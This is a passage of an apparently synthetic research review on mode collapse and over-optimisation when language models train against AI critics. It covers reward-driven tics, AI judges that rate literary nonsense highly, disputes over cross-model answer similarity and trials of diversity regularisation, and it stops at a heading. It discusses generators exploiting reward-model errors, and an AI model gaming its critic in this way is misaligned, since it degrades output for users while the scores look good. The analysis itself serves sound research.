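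The causal explanation is convincing, though it relies on the audit, the parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions, and the contents of the fine-tuning data. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this explanation directly. People noticed the tic while reading answers, and no automatic evaluation had detected it.

The case is much weaker as evidence about AI feedback. OpenAI does not say whether an AI critic produced the reward. A model of some kind probably did the scoring, since playfulness is hard to score with a simple program, but it could have been a reward model trained on human choices. People might well have rewarded the first goblins too, since OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless and even charming. The case shows that a generator can settle on a tic that its reward favours, but not that the tic would have been less likely with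 human raters.

The collapse is also narrow. Much like the boilerplate reported in Constitutional AI, the goblins appeared in answers that may have differed in every other respect.

### Names and lighthouses

A model can also pick up a tic from its training data, with no reward involved. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) describe earlier work by Hamilton and Mimno, who investigated why one open model kept writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. The model's post-training data were public, so Hamilton and Mimno could trace the pattern to 3,053 stories in the data.

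Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured how common such repetition is. They had 20 models write stories in four languages and calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from one model's stories share a first name. With ordinary prompting, this chance averaged 7.3%, about the same as if the names were drawn at random from a list of 14 equally common ones. The most common names vary by model and language. Elara is typical of Google's Gemma models, and Elias is typical of some others. Switching on a model's reasoning mode made no difference.

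The lighthouse stories fit the results for Olmo 3, whose largest losses of diversity came from training it to imitate examples. The mentions of goblins began with a reward, but they too reached GPT-5.5 at least partly through imitation. A repeated phrase in a released model's output is therefore poor evidence that a critic rated it highly.

### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested GPT models as judges of writing, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star. He began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each text's literary quality out of 10.

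Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. One of the most extreme texts, which included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", earned a high rating. Nonsense also affected judgments unrelated to style. When Heilig added it to an argument, the models could rate the argument higher or lower.

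These tests measured a model's preferences as a judge. Heilig infers a larger concern from them, that a preference for nonsense could pass from one version to the next because AI companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work during development. He did find the effect in successive versions, as one would expect if each had trained against a judge with that preference. But successive versions may also share training text, human preference data or even a base model, any of which could preserve the preference without an AI judge. Showing that judges had shaped the models' own prose would require training a generator against such a judge and comparing its writing before and after.

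A rough calculation shows why the inference is plausible but far from certain. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and gives ornate nonsense an extra 0.1, and the reference model writes that way once in 10,000 answers. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal generator would do so about three times in 10,000, too rarely for anyone to notice. At a beta of 0.01, it would do so in about 69% of its answers. Text as strange as Heilig's extreme examples is presumably much rarer than one answer in 10,000, so the generator might never produce it during training and never be rewarded for it. Milder ornament, such as one odd bodily metaphor per paragraph, is more likely to appear during training and be rewarded.

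Repeating the experiment on newer models is difficult. After Heilig published details of a similar test in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The model could also have learned the published phrases from ordinary training data. In either case, a model's rating of a phrase it recognises no longer reliably measures its taste, so further tests need phrases that haven't been published.

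Rare vocabulary alone may not explain the high ratings. In *What is Good?* (2026), a language model scored literary passages before and after the researchers weakened one feature at a time. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by only 0.41 points on average, with a spread of 0.46 across replications, while damaging the structure lowered them by 2.8 points and removing the author's voice by 2.3. This does not contradict Heilig, because removing rare words from good prose is a different test from adding them to plain prose. His nonsense may also have had a rhythm or manner that the models treated as voice. The models' explanations would not be a reliable guide, since *What is Good?* also found that a judge's stated reasons did not always match its scoring.

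The preference for familiar text that researchers have found in other critics doesn't fit this case either, because Heilig's phrases are highly unfamiliar. AI judges evidently do not share one simple bias towards predictable writing, so a developer can't assume that a judge's errors will always push a generator towards bland text.

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, was not involved in the research. He agreed that nonsense can short-circuit an AI's rational judgment, but told AFP he was not sure people are very different. He argued that almost every form of intelligence will have biases and blind spots.

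Human ratings of AI-generated art and fiction give some support to his view. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) point out in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that people in controlled studies often rate AI-generated works above human ones, although the same works can seem generic and hollow. They argue that models systematically produce kitsch because of how developers train them. Readers in their own study found AI-generated stories kitschier, once the researchers had controlled for what each reader meant by the word. People can apparently give high ratings to work that has this fault, so human ratings would not necessarily have kept it out of training. But kitsch is usually easy to understand, and enjoying it is different from admiring a sentence that means nothing. Having a panel of readers rate Heilig's own texts would test Shevlin's point most directly.

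Even if readers are, on average, as easily impressed as a judge that prefers the nonsense in nearly every run, their votes would probably be more divided than its verdicts. Shevlin's reply addresses whether people are biased, but not whether they all share the same bias at the same strength.

He also warned that the effect leaves processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions. An author would have to discover the weakness and decide to exploit it, but reinforcement learning can exploit it without anyone deciding to.

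### Repetition within and across models

Different companies' models might converge on the same answers if developers train them on similar text and against similar critics. Jiang and colleagues, who collected the 25 human ratings per answer, also made the best-known measurements of this. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model received 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and gave 50 answers to each. Jiang and colleagues then measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings, where 1 is the closest possible match.

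When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising". Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, although a match within one family is less surprising.

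The paper's main example was a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues took 1,250 answers from 25 models, reduced their embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them. They described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues published a reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, in September 2026. They asked 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, collecting 9,000 new answers. They also used answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 of the original models.

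Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to different requests, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2. But answers to different requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen in the air, may share no subject, vocabulary or format. Any two sensible answers to one request would be more alike, whether people or models wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer.

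| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (by AI labels) | 0.70 | 20% |

Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same request. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can therefore have a similarity above 0.8, so the threshold is a poor test of whether two answers share an idea.

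Some of the effect remains under the stricter baseline. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Taken at face value, the figures imply that at least 43% to 52% of the same-request pairs expressed the same idea, because with fewer such pairs the total could not have reached 61.2%. This bound is rough because the percentages come from different sets of models and requests, and the 61.2% may count whole sets of answers by their average similarity instead of individual pairs.

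The time metaphors can be checked more directly by counting what each answer compares time to. Claude Fable 5 labelled the 750 new answers, and 80.5% of them used a river. A sculptor came next at 18.4%, followed by a pickpocket at 16.4% and a weaver at 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that chose one, the river's share was 85.1%, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. In the original models' answers, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%.

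Schaeffer and colleagues are right that "two clusters" misdescribes these answers. The answers have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, which makes them more concentrated than two equal groups would be. Two answers drawn at random from the new set would both mention a river about 65% of the time. The tail still matters for choosing a remedy, because it shows that the models can produce other metaphors without retraining. However, much of it came from five models that tend to answer with lists of options, so it may not be present in every model.

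The topic of time also favoured the original argument. Of the 12 topics, it produced the least variety within individual models and the third least when Schaeffer and colleagues pooled all the models' answers. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for about 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. This is still considerable repetition, but much less than the river example suggests.

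The evidence that different models are hard to tell apart has a similar weakness. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were completely interchangeable. Eight is closer to the figure for distinctive models, but no one has worked out the figure for a varied group of human writers.

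Neither team has a usable set of human answers, and this same gap affects the whole dispute. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a large group of people might choose that comparison very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced writers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use it as a baseline. Without human answers, neither team can calculate the kind of ratio that Skobelev and colleagues used for surveys and programs.

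Newer models are not obviously free of the problem. The similarity among answers from the same model averaged 0.805 across the 15 models and 12 topics, in line with the original report. The 15 included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as older models such as GPT-4o.

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues revised their paper. The caption for the time metaphors now refers to "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional projection instead of "two primary clusters", though the main text still refers to two visual clusters. They now describe the similarity between answers to different requests as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline". They kept the similarity figures that Schaeffer and colleagues had questioned.

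The revision also softened the paper's conclusion about remedies. Jiang and colleagues had argued that, because min-p had failed, solutions were needed "at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues objected that min-p had never been shown to increase diversity, and that rewording the request did raise their diversity scores. The new version presents training as one part of a broader approach, alongside changes at the time of use. Jiang and colleagues compared only finished models, so their study cannot separate the influence of AI critics from that of training data or other causes.

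## Trials of diversity regularisation

Ordinary training does not reward a generator for varying its answers, because each answer is scored without regard to the others. Diversity regularisation encourages variety by changing the objective, the rewards or the choice of training examples. In most published trials, it raised the variety scores that the researchers had chosen. It is less clear whether users would be better off, because those scores can miss differences that people notice, and a generator can also spread its output over many answers that the critic rates highly but people rate poorly.

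### A separate weight for entropy

The KL penalty combines two quantities. It is the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the generator's answers are under the reference model, minus the entropy of the generator's own answers. One beta multiplies both, so a developer can't ask for more variety without also tying the generator more closely to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues, who showed how ordinary training exaggerates a divided vote, propose a method called Soft Preference Learning that separates the two. It maximises

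$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;+\; \lambda H(\pi) \;-\; \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ is the new entropy weight. Setting $\lambda$ equal to $\beta$ gives back the usual KL penalty. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the optimal odds are now

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\lambda} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

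Training raises the vote's odds to a power that depends only on the entropy weight, $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 1, the power is also 1, so an 80/20 vote produces an 80/20 split in the output, provided the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. Ordinary training at a beta of 0.1 gives the favourite 99.9999%. The reference model still has a little influence when $\lambda$ is 1. At the same beta, reference odds of 10 to 1 multiply the output odds by only 1.26.

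Proportional shares reproduce the votes used in training, even when those votes come from a critic. The readers split 55/45 in favour of the rhymed sea poem, but the critic picks it 98 times out of 100. With an entropy weight of 1, a generator trained on the critic's labels would write the unrhymed poem twice in every hundred attempts. This improves on ordinary training, which would practically never produce it, but training on the readers' votes would produce it 45 times. If the critic returns the same label every time, no finite entropy weight can preserve the other answer.

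The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ acts like a sampling temperature applied to whole answers instead of single words, so the most probable answer always stays the most probable. Raising the temperature word by word doesn't guarantee that, and it soon produces broken text. Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human comparisons of chat answers. They held $\beta$ at 0.1, trained models with a range of entropy weights up to 1.1, and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine combinations, and on six of them it beat every sampling method they tried.

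Quality still fell at the highest entropy weights, and the best results came from settings between the ordinary penalty and proportional shares. Slocum and colleagues suspect the cause was noise in the labels, which the usual sharpening would have helped remove.

A further trial trained models on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI preference labels, and measured how often they solved maths problems within 128 attempts. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO at 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result at 128. This is one of the few trials in which a diversity term worked on AI labels. But the trial measured success against an answer key, so the result is weak evidence about tasks in which the labels reflect taste.

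### Equal shares for good answers

Even a critic that gives every good answer the same reward leaves a rare one rare, because equal rewards preserve the reference model's odds. GX-Chen and colleagues change this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a reward threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model is most likely to give, called the anchor $z$. Every good answer $y$ then receives the reward

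$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and answers below the threshold keep their original reward. The rarer a good answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. In the formula for the optimum, the bonus exactly cancels the reference probability, so all good answers end up equally likely.

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, addresses the tendency of models to learn more often from outcomes that are already common. It divides each reward by the outcome's current frequency, estimated from a group of sampled answers, so a common outcome no longer receives more total reward than an equally good rare one. Without a KL penalty, training settles when each outcome's frequency is proportional to its reward.

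Suppose a generator writes sea poems on three subjects, all of which deserve a reward of 1, and beta is 0.1. For inverse scaling, the table leaves out the KL penalty.

| Subject | Starting share | Reward under MARA | Initial reward under inverse scaling | Final share under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor | 70% | 1.00 | 1.43 | 33% |
| Storm | 25% | 1.10 | 4.00 | 33% |
| Gulls | 5% | 1.26 | 20.00 | 33% |

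Under ordinary KL-penalised training, the shares would end where they started, at 70%, 25% and 5%. MARA's rewards stay fixed during training, while inverse scaling's rewards change with the shares. All three inverse scaling rewards equal 3 when the subjects are equally common.

The methods give different results when the answers are not equally good. If the critic scores the gull poem at only 0.5, half the score of each of the other two, inverse scaling settles at 20% for the gull poem and 40% for each of the others. MARA's result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the gull poem almost vanishes, at about one poem in 4,000. At 0.4, it makes up a third of the poems despite its lower score.

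Giving each kind of output a share proportional to its reward can also favour mediocre work. Suppose a judge gives 10 points to each of ten kinds of poem and 5 points to each of a hundred duller kinds. The duller kinds would together make up 83% of the output because there are so many of them.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on a task with a checkable reward. A small Qwen model had to produce either 1 or 2 in the right format, with equal reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, while many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The optimum cannot explain why the rest settled on 2, so the drift during training that Sinha and colleagues describe is a likelier cause.

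Another test of MARA used an AI critic. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on user requests against a learned reward model, and a different reward model then scored its answers to creative requests. The standard version of MARA scored 1.45, compared with 1.28 for the same training algorithm without it. The average number of functionally different answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14, but the standard errors were about 0.25, so the rise could be due to chance. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, did not improve. A version of MARA with a different form of KL penalty averaged 4.62 functionally different answers, but its diversity of meaning only matched that of ordinary training.

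Inverse probability scaling produced larger gains on problems with a known, finite set of valid answers. Sinha and colleagues used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model proposes as many explanations as it can that fit the given evidence, and measured what share of the valid explanations each trained model found.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
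| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

The causal-graph result varied with the settings. With groups of four samples, the method found only 18% of the valid graphs, barely more than ordinary training did, because four samples give a poor estimate of how common an outcome is. Larger groups usually did better, but the improvement was not steady.

Both teams also generated drug-like molecules with computed rewards, but their baseline results differ. On a task that both call ALL-AMIDE, GX-Chen and colleagues report that the existing method, REINVENT, needed about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 good molecules. In the trial by Sinha and colleagues, REINVENT found only one in 5,000 evaluations. The set-ups must have differed in some important way, so the large improvement over REINVENT on this task is weak evidence for inverse scaling.

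Applying inverse scaling to open-ended writing raises a problem that HypoSpace avoids, because two poems seldom match word for word. If each of 16 sampled poems counts as its own outcome, every frequency is 1/16 and every reward grows by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. A person or a model therefore has to decide which poems are of the same kind. MARA needs no such grouping, but it equalises individual texts, so a subject that the generator can word in a thousand acceptable ways would get a hundred times the share of one that it can word in ten.

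### Rare answers as training examples

A developer can change the training examples and leave the objective alone. In ordinary preference training on a model's own answers, the algorithm pairs the answer with the highest reward against the one with the lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO training step but choose the pair differently. They sample a pool of answers to a prompt, score them, and form one group from those near the top of the reward range and another from those near the bottom. The preferred example is the most unusual answer in the top group, and the rejected example is the most ordinary one in the bottom group. A margin sets how far the top group extends below the highest reward and how far the bottom group extends above the lowest. With a margin of zero the method is the same as ordinary selection, and with a margin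 of 50% every answer belongs to one of the groups.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual an answer is: its improbability under the model, the rarity of its words, and a large Llama model's choice of the most and least diverse answers.

In their first trial, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. A simple rule gave the reward by checking the format. Before training, the model named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 characters and divided the number of different names by the number of valid outputs, then did the same for cities and jobs. The average of the three results was 24% for the starting model. It fell to 9% after ordinary DPO on freshly generated answers and rose to 54% with the new selection rule, while nearly all outputs kept the right format.

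Their second trial used a learned reward model, ArmoRM, as the AI critic. The generator had to list five words for a story with a given title. With a margin of 30%, its lists contained 75% more different words than DPO's, but the reward was 6% lower. For the title *The Eyes of the World*, DPO used "witness" in 11 of 16 lists and produced 31 different words, while the new method produced 58 at the same average reward.

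Using an AI judge, Llama, to choose unusual answers worked worst, increasing the number of different words by only 2% over the starting model. Choosing answers by their improbability increased it by 35%, and choosing them by word rarity increased it by 16%.

Lanchantin and colleagues then had the untrained model write full stories from each set of words, which exposed the cost of variety.

| Source of the words | Different words in the stories | Reward-model score |
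|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| New method, 10% margin | 737 | 0.1625 |
| New method, 30% margin | 814 | 0.1600 |
| New method, 50% margin | 921 | 0.1528 |

DPO had raised the score by 0.0029, and the widest margin lowered it by almost four times as much. ArmoRM supplied both the training reward and this quality score, so the figures can't show whether readers would have noticed a loss or agreed that DPO's stories were better.

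### Differences within a group of answers

Algorithms such as GRPO already sample several answers to each prompt, so they can reward an answer for differing from the others in its group. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so an unusual answer with a quality score of zero gets no reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes DARLING and reruns it as a baseline for its own method, MODA.

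MODA samples six answers to each prompt and tells the model before each one that it has a different numbered role, from 1 to 6. The numbers carry no description, so the model has to work out for itself how role 3 should differ from role 5. The reward for each answer is

$$w_q\, q(y) + w_d\, g(y)\, d(y) - \text{penalties}$$

Here $q$ is a quality reward based on a learned reward model, and $d$ is the distance in meaning to the most similar of the other five answers, with weights $w_q$ and $w_d$. The gate $g$ is 1 if the answer's quality passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold for each prompt depends on the scores of five answers from the untrained model. Because $d$ uses only the most similar answer, one eccentric answer can't raise $d$ for five identical ones. The penalties cover excessive length, a change of language, and mentions of the role number.

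When asked a hundred times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before training and 40 after. On held-out requests from Infinity-Chat, the effective number of different answers, calculated from embeddings, rose from 1.8 to 4.4. The score from a separate classifier, which judged whether pairs of answers differed, rose less, from 0.40 to 0.47. The two measures use different scales, but a large rise in the embedding measure was also to be expected because training had rewarded something close to embedding distance.

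*Forty Shades of Blue* shows that varied answers can still be alike in a new way. When asked for a well-received book, the untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, which would earn a perfect score on a count of distinct titles. But three of the titles began with "The Night", and a fourth was *The Midnight Library*.

In the headline result, variety and quality rose together, with average accuracy on seven standard tests increasing from 62.9% to 73.2%. However, the model was tested in its ordinary mode, without a role number, so these scores don't measure the quality of the varied answers. Most of the gain also came from two multiple-choice tests on which every other trained version of the model improved too. When the trials did score the varied answers, quality sometimes fell. With the model's reasoning mode on, embedding diversity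 on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many acceptable answers, rose from 0.26 to 0.80, while the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In one rerun of DARLING, on prompts asking for research paper proposals, diversity more than tripled from the starting model's level, but quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. That rerun comes from a paper promoting a competing method, so it may not have used DARLING's best settings.

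Removing parts of MODA's reward showed why it needs them. Training for diversity alone gave the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Adding the quality and diversity rewards together without a gate worked only within a narrow range of weights, because a small diversity weight did little and larger ones reduced accuracy.

### Novelty

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from game-playing agents, which explore more when rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. During training, a small additional network predicts how the generator's next word will change the model's internal representation of the text. The generator receives a bonus proportional to the prediction error, which is large when the context is unfamiliar. As similar contexts recur, the predictions improve and the bonus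 shrinks. The generator receives the bonus only when it picks a word other than its most probable one, which happens about 20% of the time.

The trials are unusual in covering both human and AI labels. The reward model learned from human comparisons for summaries of Reddit posts, and from the AI labels in UltraFeedback for general instructions. Sun and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on each task and sampled ten answers to each prompt. Compared with ordinary RLHF, reward-model scores were about the same or slightly higher, and the share of distinct word sequences was 15–40% higher on summaries and 9–23% higher on instructions.

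The curiosity bonus affected wording more than meaning. Ordinary RLHF had made summaries of the same post much more alike in meaning than before reinforcement learning, and the bonus recovered only 6–18% of the lost diversity. On instructions, it recovered 17–48%, so on both tasks the answers of all four models remained more alike in meaning than before reinforcement learning. The two tasks differ in much more than the source of their labels, so the higher recovery on instructions doesn't mean that the method suits AI labels better.

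When Sun and colleagues applied the curiosity bonus to every word instead of a fifth of them, the diversity of one model's summaries stayed about the same, and the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.88. A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward but increased diversity. The formula for the optimum predicts the increase in diversity, but Kirk and colleagues found the opposite in their summarisation experiment.

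### Variety that the measure misses

An entropy term is useful only if entropy falls when variety does. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, found image generators in which it doesn't. These generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many small steps. At each step, the network predicts where the picture should move next, and the algorithm adds a fixed amount of fresh noise. The entropy of one step is therefore

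$$\frac{d}{2}\left(1 + \ln 2\pi s^2\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $s^2$ is the variance of the added noise. Nothing in this expression depends on the network. Training can steer every portrait towards the same face, and the entropy will not change, because training moves only the point around which the noise falls. Tan and colleagues confirmed this in practice. The entropy stayed flat while the portraits and living rooms that a trained model produced became visibly alike. A rule that forbade any fall in entropy would have reported perfect compliance throughout.

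Their remedy measures the spread of images in the features of an image-recognition network, which respond more to content than to pixel-level noise. They report better trade-offs between quality and diversity on two image generators. When the reward comes from a neural network, they take the features from PickScore, a model for scoring images, to save computing time. If PickScore also supplies the reward, neither the reward nor the safeguard can detect differences between images that PickScore can't represent.

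Language models don't have this exact problem, since training can change the entropy of each word. But entropy doesn't distinguish between wording and ideas. A generator that writes about one subject in a hundred equally likely wordings has an entropy of 4.6, while one that covers ten equally likely subjects, with a single wording for each, has an entropy of 2.3. An entropy bonus would be twice as large for the hundred wordings of one subject. The Olmo 3 stories moved in this direction even without such a bonus.

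A diversity measure based on meaning is harder to satisfy with synonyms, but a generator can still exploit it. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that without the penalty for changing language, quality dropped in some cases because the model had begun mixing languages. An embedding model can place an answer partly in another language far from other answers even if it contains the same idea. The penalty prevents only language mixing, which the researchers had already noticed.

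Some measures also track human judgement poorly. Jain and colleagues found that a score based on how well a text compresses had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's judgements of whether pieces of creative writing differed, while a measure of vocabulary had a correlation of 0.70. Lanchantin and colleagues report both kinds of measure for their stories, and the word counts deserve more weight than the compression scores. The Llama judge of diversity may have lacked the task-specific instructions that helped Jain and colleagues' AI judges to match people. But a judge that matches people on ordinary answers may not stay accurate once a model is trained to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

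Quality-diversity search relies on AI ratings more heavily than any of the training methods. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes new texts based on earlier ones, and AI feedback determines each text's quality and kind. The search keeps the better texts and continues looking for good texts of other kinds. As Sun and colleagues point out, this happens when the model is in use and involves no retraining. The generator's weights therefore can't absorb the AI rater's preferences, but the search can still find texts that exploit them. In the paper's human study, people disagreed with some of the AI's high scores, so a collection that the AI rates as good and varied can be less impressive to a human reader.

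### More kinds of what the critic scores highly

None of these methods gives the critic new information about what people want. Suppose a critic gives high scores to stories that end in a wedding and low scores to all others. With a threshold between the two scores, MARA would make weddings on a beach, in a castle and at a registry office equally common. This would reduce mode collapse, since the effective number of settings would rise from about one to three, but it would not reduce over-optimisation or help readers who want a different ending.

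Diversity regularisation can even make over-optimisation worse. Suppose the reference model writes ornate nonsense once in 10,000 answers, and the critic scores it as highly as three good kinds of story. Ordinary KL-penalised training would keep the nonsense at one in 10,000. If each kind counts as one outcome, MARA and inverse scaling would both raise it to a quarter of the output. The reference model's low probability for strange text is the generator's main protection against the critic's mistakes, and MARA's bonus cancels that probability for every answer above the threshold. Diverse Preference Optimization carries a similar risk, because the most unusual high-scoring answer is a likely one for the critic to have misjudged. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that more diversity can preserve undesirable kinds of output if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

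The trials could not have detected this. In those with checkable rewards, such as HypoSpace, there was no mistaken critic for the model to exploit. Those with learned reward models measured quality with the same model, another model or standard tests. Sun and colleagues asked people to compare sets of answers, but for only 25 prompts, and asked only which set was more diverse. No trial of a training method described here had people rate the quality of the more varied answers.

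A threshold can cancel the effect of milder scoring errors. If a critic scores wedding stories at 0.9 and equally good stories at 0.8, ordinary training at a beta of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a wedding story by 22,000. MARA with a fixed threshold of 0.7 removes this advantage, because both kinds pass. Small but consistent preferences, like those of the AI judge in the short-story study, would then do no harm among answers that are good enough. But the threshold must be low enough to admit the answers that the critic underrates. GX-Chen and colleagues set theirs at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards in their trial with a learned reward model. If enough of a batch consists of wedding stories, only wedding stories will pass such a threshold, however small their lead in score.

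## Trials of mixed critics and of prompting for variety

Rewarding a generator for variety does not correct the critic that scores its outputs. Developers can instead change the feedback by combining critics with different preferences and errors, which could in principle reduce both over-optimisation and mode collapse. They can also leave the trained model unchanged and prompt it for several answers at once, but this can only bring out variety that the model still has.

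### The effective size of a panel

The simplest mixture is a panel, in which several language models judge the same answers and the developer averages their scores or takes a majority vote. How much this helps depends on how far their errors overlap. By the formula for averaging raters, $n$ critics whose errors have an average correlation of $r$ are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent critics. Ten critics whose errors correlate at 0.6 therefore count as about 1.6, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1.7.

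Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this number for nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and five of them would have been equivalent to nearly 2. The correlation was close to the rough estimate of 0.42 for the 21 judges in *JudgeProfile*.

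The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. A panel may still be the safer choice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell which judge is best.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Claude and Gemini made the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60, and a panel of the best judge from each developer counted as only 1.9 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison favours people because their majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them share isn't counted.

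For preserving variety, disagreement within a panel matters more than the panel's accuracy. Kohli's judges were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 items. If a developer records a 6–3 vote as a two-thirds preference, then starting from even odds and with a beta of 0.1, the optimal odds in favour of the winner are 1,024 to 1. Recording only the winner would make the vote look unanimous and push the odds much higher. But how divided the judges were on an item correlated only 0.30 with how divided people were, so a generator trained on the panel's vote shares could keep variety where people agree and lose it where they don't.

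### Training against several reward models

The best evidence about training comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five copies of a small language model, changing only the random seed, and turned each copy into five reward models for each task. A task's 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

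A generator trained against one reward model can exploit that model's mistakes, and combining the scores of five models cancels some of them. Groups of five models with different pretraining worked better than groups with the same pretraining, and both worked better than a single reward model. With every group, however, assistants trained to be helpful still overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long. All the reward models for a task had learned from the same data, which probably explains why they rewarded the same faults.

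*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the number of reward models grows, training on their average approaches the result of training on the true reward, provided that their errors average out. If they share a bias, training instead approaches the optimum for the biased average, so even a thousand critics that all favour weddings would pass on that preference in full. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier experiments that building critics from different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors once a generator is trained against those critics.

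### Judges with personas

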